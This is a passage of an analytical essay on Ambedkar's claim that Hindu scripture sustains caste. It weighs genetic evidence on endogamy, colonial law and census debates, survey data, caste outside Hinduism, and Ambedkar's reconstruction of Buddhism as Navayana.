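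Merchants, like Brahmins, could use a state in this way. In the kingdom of Marwar, also in the eighteenth century, they pressed their ideals of vegetarianism and bodily austerity on everyone who wanted to count as Hindu. Cherian describes in *Merchants of Virtue* how they did this through legal strategies and alliances with elites, and how "Hindu" came to mean the opposite of "Untouchable". Their ideal was stricter on meat than Manu, who calls eating it no sin but promises great rewards to people who abstain (5.56). Cherian (2023), in *The rise of merchant castes and the creation of Hindu-ness*, also cites historians Nicholas Dirks and Sumit Guha, who showed that kings were central to caste politics and that caste orders changed over time and did not rest on Brahmin scripture alone.

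The state in Marwar was dividing Hindus from untouchables before the British ruled there, so defenders of Hinduism cannot blame the British for that division. But critics who blame Manu have to explain why merchants whose ideals differed from his did much the same thing.

### Ideals that reached people without Sanskrit

Davis's largest claim for the law books is that dharmashastra has had "a tremendous hold on the moral imagination of Hindu society", though he adds that historians still need fuller studies of how its ideas affected practical law. At least nine commentaries on the Manusmriti survive, written over roughly a thousand years, and scribes had to keep copying them by hand. This proves the book's prestige among scholars but is weaker evidence of its standing with anyone else, since Brahmins also wrote at length about Vedic sacrifices that very few people could afford.

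Better evidence comes from works in the languages people spoke. In his undelivered speech, Ambedkar recalled the *Dasbodh*, a treatise in Marathi verse by the seventeenth-century Brahmin saint Ramdas. Ramdas asks whether Hindus can accept an untouchable as their guru because he is learned, and answers no. This resembles Manu's rule against Shudras who teach Brahmins their duty, but a villager could understand it without having heard of Manu. *Caste and its histories in colonial India* traces another route, through a tradition of conservative commentary that set Brahmins against non-Brahmins. This tradition began in the sultanate of Ahmadnagar, circulated through Banaras and western India in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and later entered the colonial archive as an authority on caste.

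None of this shows that most people accepted the ideal. Devotees honoured Chokhamela, a Mahar, as a saint, so a different ideal was available in the same region and language. Ambedkar's argument about belief depends most on whether the law books governed how people thought about rank, but the views of Hindus who left no writings are mostly lost.

### How old is marriage within the group?

Marriage is the easiest custom to check against the law books, because it leaves traces in DNA. In *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*, Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues (2013) studied 73 groups from the subcontinent. Most Indian groups descend from a mixture of two ancient populations, one related to Central Asians, Middle Easterners and Europeans, and one with no close relatives outside the subcontinent. When such populations mix, their descendants inherit long stretches of DNA from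 each, and every later generation breaks these into shorter pieces. The length of the pieces today therefore gives a rough date for the mixing.

The dates of mixture ranged from about 4,200 to 1,900 years ago. After that, mixture became rare even between closely related groups. Moorjani and colleagues attribute this change to a shift to endogamy.

Basu, Sarkar-Roy and Majumder (2016) studied 367 people from 20 populations, two of them from the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, in *Genomic reconstruction of the history of extant populations of India*. They found that endogamy rapidly replaced mixing between populations about 70 generations ago, mainly among upper castes and speakers of Indo-European languages. The timing varied more among tribal populations.

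The date implied by 70 generations depends on the assumed length of a generation. A newspaper report quoted in a post on the scholars' mailing list Indology (2016) put the change around 1,500 years ago, under the Gupta emperors. *The Geographic Origins of Ethnic Groups in the Indian Subcontinent* equates 70 generations with "more than 2,000 years", and mentions another study that placed endogamy much later, around the time of foreign invasions in the north. At 22 years per generation, the total is 1,540 years, which puts the change in the late fifth century CE, while at 29 years it is 2,030, which puts the change at about the start of the common era. Davis dates the Manusmriti to roughly the second century, so the generation length determines whether the change came before or after the book.

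Some groups stopped marrying outsiders even earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Indian population bottlenecks* (2018) quotes the geneticist David Reich on the Vysya, a middle caste of about five million people in Andhra Pradesh. They descend from a small number of ancestors who lived between 3,000 and 2,000 years ago, and have taken in almost no outsiders since. Reich's team found similar signals in a third of the groups it analysed. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, a larger study of 2,762 whole genomes, also finds a major shift towards endogamy after the ancient populations mixed.

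These methods date the mixing of broad ancestries, so marriages between groups of similar ancestry could continue for centuries and leave little trace. They also rely on samples from living people. If two castes merged in the year 900, researchers can't sample them separately today, so the castes that stayed separate look more typical than they were.

Still, the studies make it very hard to believe that the British invented marriage within the group. Genetic data cannot show why families refused outside matches, whether because of scripture, property, language or fear of the neighbours, or even whether the groups ranked each other at all. The findings may seem to conflict with Dirks and Guha, but they don't, because a caste can marry within itself for two thousand years while its rank rises and falls with its influence at court.

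The practice also does not match Manu very closely. He allows twice-born men to take wives from lower varnas, so a jati that admits nobody for centuries is following a much stricter rule. Later jurists listed marriage between varnas among the practices forbidden in the present age, but they seem to have been following existing custom.

### Castes in India and the call of 1936

In his 1916 paper *Castes in India*, Ambedkar argued that Manu codified caste but could not have created it, because no people would have let one man's laws degrade them unless they were already living that way. He also rejected the theory that the Brahmins had imposed caste on everyone else, calling it "incorrect in thought and malicious in intent".

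Ambedkar's own explanation began with a group that has as many men as women and wants to stop its members marrying out. Whenever a husband or wife dies, the surviving spouse has no spare partner within the group and may look outside it. The group can burn a widow with her husband or forbid her to remarry. It will not burn a widower, because men make the rules, and few widowers will stay celibate, so it finds him a bride among girls still too young to marry. Ambedkar thought widow-burning, enforced widowhood and child marriage began this way, and that people praised wifely devotion afterwards because the customs were too shocking to go without justification.

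Only the Brahmins kept all three customs strictly, so Ambedkar inferred that they had closed themselves off first. Other classes copied them, as people tend to copy prestigious people they meet every day. The closer a caste was to the Brahmins, the more of the customs it imitated. "Some closed the door," he wrote, and "Others found it closed against them," so they had to marry among themselves because no other group would marry them.

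The genetic evidence gives this theory mixed support. Ambedkar described caste as the division of a population that had already largely mixed, and Moorjani and colleagues found mixture followed by endogamy. Basu and colleagues' result for the upper castes loosely fits a change that began at the top. The Vysya fit less well, because they are a middle caste in the south and may have become endogamous earlier than many upper castes. Nobody has established when the Brahmins became endogamous, and Ambedkar offered no date.

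In his 1916 paper, Ambedkar argued that Manu did not create caste and wrote that "Preaching did not make the caste system neither will it unmake it." This may seem to contradict his call, twenty years later, for Hindus to destroy the authority of the shastras.

The two positions are compatible if what started caste can differ from what sustains it. A feud that began over a field can last a century because each generation learns to hate the other side. Ending it then requires dealing with the hatred, and giving back the field may not help. Ambedkar drew this distinction himself in 1916. He wrote that the three marriage customs had supported caste in its early days, but that it had since become embedded in the Hindu mind, where "it needs no prop but belief", like a weed on the surface of a pond. So when he told Sant Ram that caste was "founded" on religious notions, he could have meant that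 those notions sustain it now.

Ambedkar's history of caste was also useful to the later campaign. In 1916 he complained that orthodox Hindus believed the shastras had deliberately created the caste system, and that they therefore thought it must be good, because the shastras cannot be wrong. This false belief about its origin helped maintain caste. Showing that Manu wrote down existing customs removes part of the reason for obeying him.

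This reading leaves some difficulties. Ambedkar thought that other classes copied the Brahmins because of their prestige, and he described the Brahmin as "idolised by scriptures". So by his own account scripture had helped caste to spread, even if Manu did not invent it, and the distinction between the origin of caste and its maintenance is less clear than his defenders might like. The sentence about preaching is harder to explain away. In 1936 he was asking reformers to change what millions of people believed, and it is hard to see how they could do so without a great deal of preaching. He may have changed his mind about what preaching could achieve. In the preface to the 1944 edition of *Annihilation of Caste*, he wrote that he had meant to work the 1916 paper into the book but had not found the time.

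## Colonial law and whether scripture sustains caste today

Courts seldom applied the law books directly before British rule, but the British ordered their judges to do so. This complicates Ambedkar's case, because some of the authority he wanted Hindus to deny was recent, and the British had helped create it.

### How British courts used the shastras

The East India Company, a trading company that conquered much of India for Britain, gained the revenues of Bengal in 1765 and soon needed courts. In *The creation of Anglo-Hindu law*, a chapter in a volume edited by Lubin, Davis and Krishnan (2012), Rosanne Rocher dates the birth of "Anglo-Hindu law" to 21 August 1772, when the Bengal government adopted a judicial plan by its governor, Warren Hastings. In suits about inheritance, marriage, caste and religious custom, judges had to follow the shastras for "Gentoos", or Hindus. Prime Legal's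 *Warren Hastings ‘Judicial Plan’* (2023) quotes Hastings as requiring that the shastras be "invariably adhered to" in these suits.

Few of the judges could read Sanskrit. *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* describes the Company's attempts to solve this problem. Hastings had eleven pandits compile a digest, which Nathaniel Halhed translated into English from a Persian version of the Sanskrit. The courts also employed pandits to tell judges what the texts required. William Jones, who became a judge in Calcutta in 1783, disliked depending on advisers whose citations he could not check, so he learned Sanskrit and published an English translation of the Manusmriti in 1794. He also began a larger digest, which H. T. Colebrooke finished after Jones's death. The courts kept their pandits until 1864, when judges had enough earlier decisions to manage without them.

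British demand led Indian scholars to write new Sanskrit law books, including one for Malabar on the south-west coast. The historian David Washbrook concluded that Hindu law, backed by British power, spread to large areas of society that had long followed local customs.

In *The Rock on Which It Is Built*, a manuscript on why caste lasted, Ambedkar copied out a colonial jurist's account of an 1814 case in which a Bengal court had to decide whether a man named Sheannauth could inherit. Sheannauth had wounded several people, tried more than once to kill his adoptive mother, and set fire to her house. The court's pandits held that only one of his proven offences, living with a Muslim woman, deserved permanent expulsion from his caste, and the court agreed.

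But the British never put Manu's whole code into force. Hastings's plan did not apply the shastras to crime, which the courts of Bengal had judged mainly by Islamic law, so it gave no effect to Manu's graded fines. Pandits at the new Sanskrit colleges mostly studied later commentaries and digests. Officials also came to doubt that texts were a good guide to what Hindus did. A Bombay regulation of 1827 put local usage first, and in 1868 Britain's Privy Council ruled in an adoption case from Madras that "clear proof of usage will outweigh the written text of law". By the time caste Hindus went to court over the tank at Mahad, it made sense for them to argue from custom.

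### The census and Dirks's thesis

Deshpande recounts that the British census of 1901 also published a hierarchy of castes for each province, which caused so much dissent that the 1911 census only counted them. Herbert Risley, the commissioner in 1901, believed that rank depended on race and that he could measure it by the shape of people's noses. Later scholars found no systematic relationship between caste and physical features.

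The India Forum's *Can a Caste Census Cause Attrition of Caste?* summarises the anthropologist Bernard Cohn's argument that the census changed what it was supposed to record. Many groups had loose boundaries and disputed memberships, but to answer the questionnaire they had to present themselves as single castes with fixed names.

In *Castes of Mind*, Dirks developed this into the best-known argument about the British and caste, that "colonialism made caste what it is today". Before British rule, he writes, people also identified themselves by temple, territory, lineage, sect or royal retinue, and these often mattered more than caste. Kings could change a group's standing by decree. The British then took real power from the kings and treated caste as a religious system that had always existed apart from politics. In Dirks's view, the idea that the four varnas could organise the whole of Indian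 society developed only under British rule.

Dirks denies that the British "simply invented" caste, although he later says that "in one sense this is precisely what happened". The denial is much easier to defend. Officials can turn many local rankings into one national system without inventing the rankings, and the genetic evidence shows that many groups had been marrying among themselves for well over a thousand years.

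### Older disputes about rank

In *Caste and its histories in colonial India*, the historian Rosalind O'Hanlon challenges a different part of the thesis. She observes that few scholars now believe the British simply invented caste, but that many still think they were the first to use Sanskrit texts to settle a caste's rank. Her counter-example is the *Jativiveka*, a guide to the castes of western India that a Brahmin named Gopinatha wrote in the fourteenth or fifteenth century. He modelled it on the parts of the Manusmriti that classify castes, and held that only Brahmins and Shudras had kept their descent pure. In 1749 pandits at the Maratha court relied on it and other texts when they ruled that the Kayasthas, a caste of scribes, were mere Shudras.

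British officials then began using the same book. O'Hanlon found it among the texts that the Sanskrit scholar H. H. Wilson consulted in 1824 about the ritual rights of Bombay's goldsmiths. Sanskrit quotations in the margins of his work suggest that local Brahmins were guiding him. James Molesworth's 1831 Marathi dictionary defined Kayasthas only as a community of writers. The 1857 edition referred readers to the *Jativiveka* and quoted its story that the caste came from degraded marriages. This partly supports Dirks, because a colonial dictionary gave the insult new authority. But the insult came from Gopinatha, and Indians had disputed it long before it appeared in Molesworth's dictionary.

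Some of the disagreement may come from differences between regions. Dirks had earlier studied a small kingdom in southern India, where, as O'Hanlon notes, Shudras could be kings. Her evidence comes from western India, where Brahmin ministers had run the government in the eighteenth century.

Guha (2013) takes a third position in *Beyond Caste*, treating caste as a complicated form of ethnicity that changed as political power changed and lasted under non-Hindu rulers and in non-Hindu communities. Ahmed (2019) places him among the scholars who think the British adapted categories that were already in wide use. The historian Ananya Chakravarti (2019), in *Caste Wasn't a British Construct*, more bluntly calls the colonial thesis false and says it lets upper-caste intellectuals keep their privileges. That might explain why some people like the thesis, but showing what is wrong with it requires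 evidence such as O'Hanlon's.

If Dirks is right, Ambedkar was mistaken to project the caste system of his own day back over many centuries. His moral criticism of Manu would still hold, since the verse about hot oil predates British rule. His advice to reformers could also stand, because a belief can sustain an institution even if most people adopted it only a few generations ago. But reformers would then have to address the state's classification of people as well as the shastras.

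O'Hanlon's findings support Ambedkar's case more. They show Hindus using texts in the Manusmriti's tradition to decide who ranked where, with serious consequences for the losers. They also show that people disputed the texts. Some Kayasthas had foot-soldiers guard a Vedic sacrifice meant to confirm their high rank. In 1861 the Bombay writer Tukaram Tatya Padval turned Gopinatha's argument around, reasoning that if nearly every caste was of mixed descent, nobody could claim to be pure. Hindus were evidently less submissive to scripture than Ambedkar sometimes suggested.

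Guha's view poses the most serious threat to Ambedkar's argument. If caste is a kind of ethnicity shaped by power, it could continue even after everyone stopped believing in the Vedas.

### The argument from four sanctions

Ambedkar tried to rule out that possibility in *The Rock on Which It Is Built*. He granted that other societies, including Rome, had been divided into similar groups, but asked why caste had endured when their divisions had vanished.

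Ambedkar wrote that people obey social rules because of four sanctions: habit (the natural sanction), public opinion (the popular sanction), law, and religion. He thought habit and public opinion were precarious unless law or religion backed them, so only law and religion could sustain an institution for long.

Ambedkar admitted that caste had once had the support of law. Manu tells the king to protect the varnas (7.35) and sets out a ritual for outcasting a man. His relatives offer water as if he had died, and a slave woman kicks over a pot. After that nobody may talk to him, sit with him or give him a share of the inheritance (11.183–185). But Ambedkar believed that people had seldom invoked this law, and he thought the British had abolished it with the Caste Disabilities Removal Act of 1850. Since caste went on "without abatement", he concluded that it had survived "solely by the force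 of Religious Sanction".

Ambedkar used the French sociologist Émile Durkheim to explain why religion was so powerful. A group punishes offences against its religion more severely than other offences because shared belief holds the group together. Believers also revere what is sacred and will defend it without being forced to. The Vedas had further authority because people tend to trust what is written in a book and because nobody may correct a revelation. Ambedkar added that critics could attack the Bible through the character of Moses or Jesus, but that Hindus could not name anyone who had heard the Vedas. A few pages earlier, however, he had reported the Hindu belief that God revealed them to the rishis.

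Much of Ambedkar's argument persuasively explains how religion can protect a custom. His case that religion alone did so is weaker, because it depends on ruling out the other sanctions, which he did too quickly.

The 1850 Act did less than he supposed. It stopped courts from depriving people of property or inheritance for losing caste or changing religion, but it did not stop a caste from expelling them. Ambedkar recognised this in section 12 of *Annihilation of Caste*, where he complained that the law still let each caste punish dissenters with excommunication, which he thought nearly as bad as death. A man who feared that punishment might keep caste rules whatever he thought of the Vedas. The survival of caste after 1850 therefore shows that it did not depend on the threat of disinheritance, but not which of the remaining supports sustained it.

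He also dismissed public opinion without giving a reason, although in Akerlof's model the fear of being outcast is enough to sustain a rule even if no scripture supports it.

Ambedkar's claim that Hindus were "the only people in the world" to make their social order sacred is also too strong. The Hebrew Bible gives the priesthood to the descendants of Aaron and the lesser duties of the sanctuary to the rest of his tribe, the Levites. The Temple in Jerusalem fell in 70 CE, yet Orthodox Jews still recognise hereditary priests and restrict whom they may marry. This example weakens his claim of uniqueness but supports his main theory, because it shows that religion can keep a distinction of birth alive for a very long time. However, a hereditary priesthood is much more limited than a ranking of everybody, and today it does not control access to necessities such as water, as caste has done.

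### What surveys have found

The best recent figures come from Deshpande's review of the evidence, written in February 2026. In the second round of the India Human Development Survey, a national study, about 30% of households admitted to practising untouchability. The true figure is probably higher, since the practice is illegal and some people will have lied. The admissions still seem informative, because in states where more households admitted to it, more Dalit households also said they had suffered from it. But the interviews took place around 2012, and no later round is publicly available.

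About 5% of Indians report a marriage between castes, a share that has not risen since the 1960s. Families still arrange an estimated 73% of marriages. Deshpande also examined more than 16,000 English-language matrimonial advertisements from 2024 and 2025. In 22% of them, the advertiser wrote "caste no bar", meaning that they would accept a partner of any caste. But 73% of advertisers stated their own caste, and only a little over 6% both wrote "caste no bar" and omitted their own.

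Ambedkar predicted that caste would continue as long as Hindus held the shastras sacred. These figures are consistent with his prediction, but equally consistent with parents wanting in-laws they can trust or fearing what the neighbours will say. The advertisements give a small reason to doubt the religious explanation, at least for people who advertise in English and are richer than most Indians. A family that thought marriage outside the caste was a sin would be unlikely to print "caste no bar", even to be polite.

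Caste also brings material advantages that people might want to keep. Deshpande and a colleague found that even poor Brahmins were better off than Dalits as a whole on most social and economic measures. The Wire's review of a book by the scholar Anand Teltumbde also stresses that caste works through labour, land and state power as well as ritual and texts.

None of these figures measure why people act as they do. Asking the 30% for their reasons would help but would not settle the matter, because someone who keeps Dalits out of his kitchen from disgust, or to preserve his standing, may sincerely say that his religion requires it.

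O'Hanlon's account of marriage is better evidence for Ambedkar. Many Hindus have believed that a wife takes on her husband's identity and substance, so a woman who marries a man of lower rank degrades herself and her family, while a man who marries a woman of lower rank loses much less. Manu's marriage law follows the same pattern, as does the old ideal of marriage as a father's gift of his daughter. Families who have never read Manu can still act on these ideas, which give them a reason to watch the caste of a daughter's husband. O'Hanlon thinks the ideas still help to keep caste hierarchical. But they can change, and among rich and educated Tamils, a show of equality between husband and wife now does more for a family's status than the old ideal.

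### Caste among Muslims, Christians and Sikhs

Many Indians who reject Hindu scripture still have caste, which counts against the claim that scripture sustains it. Deshpande writes that every religion in India has divisions resembling caste, and that researchers have documented untouchability among Muslims. In a government labour survey of 2021–22, nearly 11% of Christians said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the official term for Dalit groups, although the state does not recognise Christians as members.

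Ambedkar answered this objection in section 19 of *Annihilation of Caste*. He accepted that Muslims, Sikhs and Christians had castes, but thought caste mattered less among them for three reasons. First, non-Hindus had other ties that held them together. Second, caste meant less in their social life. A Muslim or a Sikh could simply name his religion, while a Hindu would also have to name his caste, and only Hindus expelled people for breaking caste rules. Third, and most importantly, the other religions did not make caste a duty. He called caste among non-Hindus "only a practice, not a sacred institution", and a "survival" from an earlier time.

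The last point is a real difference, and it matters to reformers because a Muslim who attacks caste can quote the Quran against it, while a Hindu must explain away the Purusha Sukta. Ambedkar supported the other two points only with general impressions, and many Indian Muslims and Christians would dispute them.

The word "survival" is a bigger problem for Ambedkar's argument. It may explain how converts came to have castes, but not why their descendants kept them for centuries. Ambedkar had pressed the same question about Hindus, and answered that habit and public opinion are too weak to preserve an institution unless law or religion supports them. By his own account, religion did not support caste among Muslims and Sikhs. Either habit and opinion are stronger than he said, or something else sustained caste, such as control of land. Whatever sustained it among Muslims could also have sustained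 it among Hindus.

The Sikhs are an especially awkward case for the view that scripture sustains caste. Ambedkar told Hindu reformers to deny the authority of the shastras, as Guru Nanak had done. Yet some four centuries after Nanak, Ambedkar himself could still name four caste groups among the Sikhs: the Jats, Rodas, Mazbis and Ramdasis.

A follower of Ambedkar could reply that Sikhs, Muslims and Christians are minorities who rent land from Hindus, work for them and want their respect, so Hindu beliefs may sustain caste even among people who do not share them. This is plausible for a Christian labourer in a Hindu village, but less so for Muslim landowners in Muslim-majority districts or for the centuries when Muslims ruled much of India.

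Ambedkar could still be right that caste is less of a burden outside Hinduism. In research still in progress, Deshpande and her colleague find that Dalits who leave Hinduism generally do better than those who stay, except those who are Muslim. She suggests that mission schools may explain the success of Dalit Christians. Converts may also have been better off before they converted, so the comparison is poor evidence about the effect of belief.

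The Indian government has also used the argument that caste belongs only to Hinduism in a way Ambedkar would not have liked. It reserves some jobs and college places for Dalits who are Hindus, Sikhs or Buddhists, but not for Dalits who are Muslims or Christians. It has defended this exclusion in court by arguing that untouchability is a feature only of Hinduism and its branches.

### Cause, justification or neither

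Ambedkar's claim that religion alone sustains caste is false. Caste exists among people whose religion does not teach it, and the sanctions he set aside can account for much of the effect he attributed to scripture.

Pandits, kings and British judges used the texts to decide people's place in the caste order, and people lost offices, rituals and inheritances as a result. Groups that lost, such as the Kayasthas, spent generations trying to overturn these rulings, which they would not have done if the texts had no effect. This evidence best supports the view that scripture serves to justify caste. It gives people who already want to keep others down a respectable reason for doing so, and it makes objectors look impious.

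A justification for caste can also help sustain it. A landowner who wants cheap labour might be ashamed to keep Dalits from a well if he could not call it his duty, and some of his neighbours might refuse to help him. Beliefs about whom a daughter may marry probably have an effect of their own. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, and they must vary a good deal between a temple town and a city office.

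The claims for Ambedkar's remedy therefore have to be more modest. Persuading Hindus to deny the authority of the shastras would be worthwhile because it would remove the best excuse for caste, but it would not give a Dalit land or stop a shopkeeper from refusing to serve him. A Dalit who gave up Hinduism would no longer have to believe that he deserved his rank, but his employer would still know his former caste.

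## Navayana Buddhism as a rebuilt value system

Ambedkar decided to leave Hinduism long before he chose another religion. In 1935 he declared that although he was born a Hindu, he would "not die as a Hindu". The India Forum's *Political Radicalism of Ambedkar's Spirituality* describes how seriously he considered Christianity, Islam and Sikhism. According to Scroll.in, he leaned towards Buddhism after shelving the idea of becoming a Sikh. In 1949 he began collecting books on Buddhism, and he studied Pali, the language of its oldest complete scriptures.

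Ambedkar's followers call his version of Buddhism Navayana, or "new vehicle". In 1936 he had told Hindus to give their religion a new doctrinal basis and warned that this might take a good deal of scraping and chipping. He later did this work himself on Buddhism, and left a record of the standard he used, what he cut and how he justified the cuts.

### Four requirements for a religion

Ambedkar set out his standard in an essay on the future of Buddhism, which the Buddhist journal *Maha Bodhi* published in May 1950. The essay now appears in *Dr. B.R. Ambedkar and His Egalitarian Revolution* (Ambedkar, 1979). It contains four requirements:

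1. A religion must supply the morality that holds a society together, because law restrains only a minority.
2. It must agree with science, which Ambedkar treated as another name for reason.
3. Its moral code must recognise liberty, equality and fraternity.
4. It must not "sanctify or ennoble poverty". Rich people may give up their wealth, but nobody should tell the poor that their condition is blessed.

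Ambedkar thought the age of new religions had passed, so people had to choose among the existing ones. Some might meet one or two of his four requirements, but as far as he knew only Buddhism met them all. He gave this conclusion "in a summary form" and compared Buddhism in detail only with Hinduism.

In that comparison he answered the Gita's justification of varna, in which Krishna says he created the four ranks according to people's innate qualities. The idea comes from Samkhya, a school of Hindu philosophy which holds that three qualities compete for dominance in everything, including each person. Ambedkar was willing to grant this, but he saw no reason why the quality dominant at a man's birth should stay dominant until his death. He remarked that Krishna would have had trouble explaining how Hitler, a signboard painter, and Mussolini, a bricklayer, became dictators. If people's qualities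 change, those qualities cannot justify a lifelong rank.

Ambedkar also compared religious founders, writing that Jesus, Muhammad and Krishna all claimed an authority that put their words beyond question, while the Buddha claimed only to show the way. According to Ambedkar, the Buddha told his disciple Ananda in the Mahaparinibbana Sutta, an account of the Buddha's last days, that his teaching rested on reason and experience. Ambedkar concluded that the Buddha's followers were free "to chip and chop", modifying or abandoning whatever no longer suited their circumstances. None of the four requirements covers this freedom, which Ambedkar had found most lacking in Manu, but without it a religion that met all four in 1950 could fail them a century later.

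Ambedkar proposed three steps for spreading Buddhism: a Buddhist bible, a reform of the *sangha* (the order of monks and nuns) and a worldwide mission. The bible came first, because few people would read through the vast Buddhist literature. He thought people could not absorb a faith from abstract dogmas, so he wanted the book to tell a story. He also wanted its style to produce "an hypnotic effect". This is an odd aim for the scripture of a religion of reason, because a hypnotised reader is not judging for himself.

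### The problems with the received Buddha

Ambedkar wrote the scripture of Navayana Buddhism himself. *The Buddha and His Dhamma*, published in 1957, the year after he died, presents the Buddha's life and teaching in short numbered verses. *Dhamma* is the Pali form of *dharma*. In the introduction he raised four problems with the traditional account, and he answered them in the book.

| Problem | Received account | Ambedkar's account |
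|---|---|---|
| Why the Buddha left home | At 29 he saw an old man, a sick man and a corpse for the first time | He opposed his clan's decision to make war on its neighbours, and chose exile |
| Whether he taught the Four Noble Truths | Life is suffering, craving causes it, it can end, and a path leads to its end | People live in misery, and dhamma exists to remove it |
| How there can be karma and rebirth without a soul | Deeds in one life shape the next | Deeds shape the moral order of society, and matter is reborn but the person is not |
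| What monks are for | To reach their own liberation | To serve other people and to show that a good society is possible |

Ambedkar called the story of the three sights absurd, because a man of 29 must have met old and sick people before. This objection takes the legend very literally. Someone can pass old people in the street for years before he realizes that he will grow old too.

Ambedkar objected to the Four Noble Truths because they "deny hope to man". He asked what any religion could do if birth itself is suffering, and wondered whether monks had added the truths later. This objection overlooks the third truth, that suffering can end, and the fourth, which describes how. But the traditional remedy is for each person to overcome his own craving, which may not help a Balai whose neighbours have blocked the path to his field. In Ambedkar's version of the first sermon, the Buddha says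 that people live "in sorrow, in misery and poverty", and asks his listeners why men do not mind enslaving others. He also tells them that right views require disbelief "in the sanctity of the Shastras", which was Ambedkar's own advice to the reformers of Lahore.

The four noble truths still appear elsewhere in the book. In a dialogue with a wanderer named Potthapada, the Buddha refuses to say whether the world is eternal, because the answer would not help anyone to live well. He says he has explained suffering, its origin, its cessation and the method of ending it. Ambedkar used the dialogue to show that the Buddha avoided speculation. If he suspected monks of inventing the four truths, he should have explained why they appear in a passage he trusted.

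To decide what the Buddha really taught, Ambedkar needed a way of sorting the scriptures. Monks had memorised the sermons long before anyone wrote them down, and he cited five suttas, or discourses, in which people misreported the Buddha during his lifetime. He thought mistakes were common over karma and rebirth, because Brahmins taught doctrines with the same names. He proposed three tests:

- A rational and logical teaching may count as the Buddha's, other things being equal.
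- A teaching that has no bearing on human welfare cannot be his.
- The Buddha's views are conclusive on matters about which he was certain, and tentative on the rest.

The distinction between certain and tentative views determines how firmly to hold a teaching. It doesn't show who taught it, so Ambedkar relied mainly on reason and welfare for that.

### How Ambedkar reworked karma

Ambedkar's treatment of karma shows how he rebuilt Buddhism. Traditional doctrine, widely shared by Buddhists and Hindus, holds that what people do in one life affects what happens to them in later ones. On this view, a child is born poor or disabled because of misdeeds in an earlier life. Believers could use this to justify caste, so Ambedkar had strong reason to change it.

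Ambedkar began with a contradiction between the Hindu doctrine of karma and the Buddha's denial of the soul. Hindus hold that each deed leaves an impression on the soul, which carries it into the next body. Ambedkar argued that without a soul, nothing could carry the impressions.

Ambedkar then appealed to science. He proposed calling past karma "inherited" instead of "transmitted", and claimed that this did the doctrine no harm. A child inherits its characteristics from its parents, through an egg and a sperm. But under the doctrine of past karma, the child would inherit its fortunes only from itself, which he called an absurdity.

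Ambedkar next turned to the suttas. In one, the Buddha asks some Jains whether they know that they existed before this life or did anything wrong in a previous one, and they admit that they do not. In another, the Buddha criticises the view that everything a person experiences comes from former actions.

Finally, Ambedkar asked why anyone would have invented such a doctrine. The only purpose he could think of was to let the state or society "escape responsibility for the condition of the poor and the lowly". He reasoned that a teacher famous for his compassion could not have supported that, so the doctrine must have come into Buddhism from outside.

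Ambedkar kept karma only as a law about societies. Good deeds sustain a good moral order and bad deeds upset it. The effects may fall on people other than the doer, and the law has "nothing to do with the fortunes or misfortunes of an individual". If a Dalit is poor, people should therefore look for the cause in what he and others have done in this life.

Ambedkar's moral objection is powerful, but his historical case is weak. The word "inherited" brings in biology, which was not part of the doctrine. The Jains' ignorance of their past lives does not show that they had none. Someone who denies that all experience comes from past deeds may still believe that some of it does.

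Buddhists also had an answer to the contradiction between rebirth and the denial of a soul. In a dialogue that Ambedkar quotes, the monk Nagasena tells King Milinda that when a man lights one lamp from another, nothing passes between them, although the second flame depends on the first. Rebirth, he says, can happen in the same way without a soul. Ambedkar even printed, in the middle of his own argument and without comment, a passage in which Nagasena says that one being's deeds cause another to be reborn, and that the second is not free of them. Ambedkar may not have finished revising the chapter.

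Ambedkar also kept some traditional terms and changed their meaning. Buddhists sort karma by whether it takes effect in this life, in the next or in some life after that. He listed the same Pali terms but translated the second and third as "remotely" and "indefinitely" effective, which leaves out any mention of later lives.

Ambedkar reinterpreted rebirth in much the same way. In his account, when a person dies, the elements of the body rejoin the general mass of earth, water, fire and air, and new beings form from the mixture. He thought this was the only rebirth the Buddha believed in, and that it agreed with the scientific principle that energy is never lost. But a dead tree is also reborn in this sense, so the doctrine, which had given people hopes and fears about their own future, now described only what happens to matter and carried no moral lesson.

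### Dhamma in place of religion

After removing God, the soul and future lives, Ambedkar said that morality remained. In 1950 he had called Buddhism a religion, but in *The Buddha and His Dhamma* he contrasted dhamma with religion, which he now defined more narrowly as belief in God and the soul, with prayers and ceremonies to please God. He argued that religion in this sense teaches people to be good to their neighbours because all are God's children, and so brings morality in indirectly, "as a side wind".

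Ambedkar defined dhamma as "right relations between man and man in all spheres of life". He wrote that a man living alone does not need it, but two people living together cannot escape it. In his view, religion tries to explain the origin of the world, while the purpose of dhamma is "to reconstruct the world".

Ambedkar gave dhamma two foundations, *prajna* (understanding) and *karuna* (compassion). His Buddha explains why neither is enough alone. Compassion without understanding may end in supporting evil. A baby does not speak evil or earn its living by evil means, but nobody would call it good, because it does not know what wrong is. Here Ambedkar has the Buddha express the idea of a responsible act from *Annihilation of Caste*.

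Ambedkar then argued that morality must be "sacred and universal". Thieves, businessmen and members of a caste each have a morality among themselves, but such a morality protects the group against everyone else. The villagers who drove out the Balais may have treated one another well. Ambedkar thought only common standards that everyone held sacred could protect the weak from the strong and stop groups from fighting for supremacy.

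Ambedkar called morality "sacred", meaning that nobody may violate it, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to revise the teaching. He could have replied that brotherhood is sacred and the rest of the teaching is open to revision. But he did not say which parts could be revised, and in this passage he asked for "common rules of morality", not principles.

### Nagpur and the twenty-two vows

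On 14 October 1956, at Nagpur in central India, Ambedkar took initiation from Buddhist monks. He then initiated the crowd and gave them twenty-two vows, as Janata Weekly's *Why are the Twenty-Two Vows Necessary for Neo-Buddhists?* recounts. Estimates of the crowd range from Outlook India's figure of about 365,000 converts to the 800,000 in Round Table India's *22 Vows of Dr. Ambedkar*, which also gets the date wrong by a day. Shaheen and Edelglass (2026), in *The New Vehicle*, give nearly half a million.

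Most of the early vows, as printed in Samaj Weekly's *22 Vows administered by Dr Babasaheb Ambedkar on 14th Oct. 1956*, reject Hinduism. Converts promise not to worship Brahma, Vishnu, Shiva, Rama or Krishna, not to make the traditional offerings to dead ancestors and not to use Brahmins' rituals. They call the idea that the Buddha was an incarnation of Vishnu "false and malicious propaganda." The ninth vow is "I believe that all human beings are equal." Later vows forbid stealing, lying and drinking alcohol. In the twenty-first, converts declare that they are being reborn, which must mean a new start in this life, given Ambedkar's view of rebirth.

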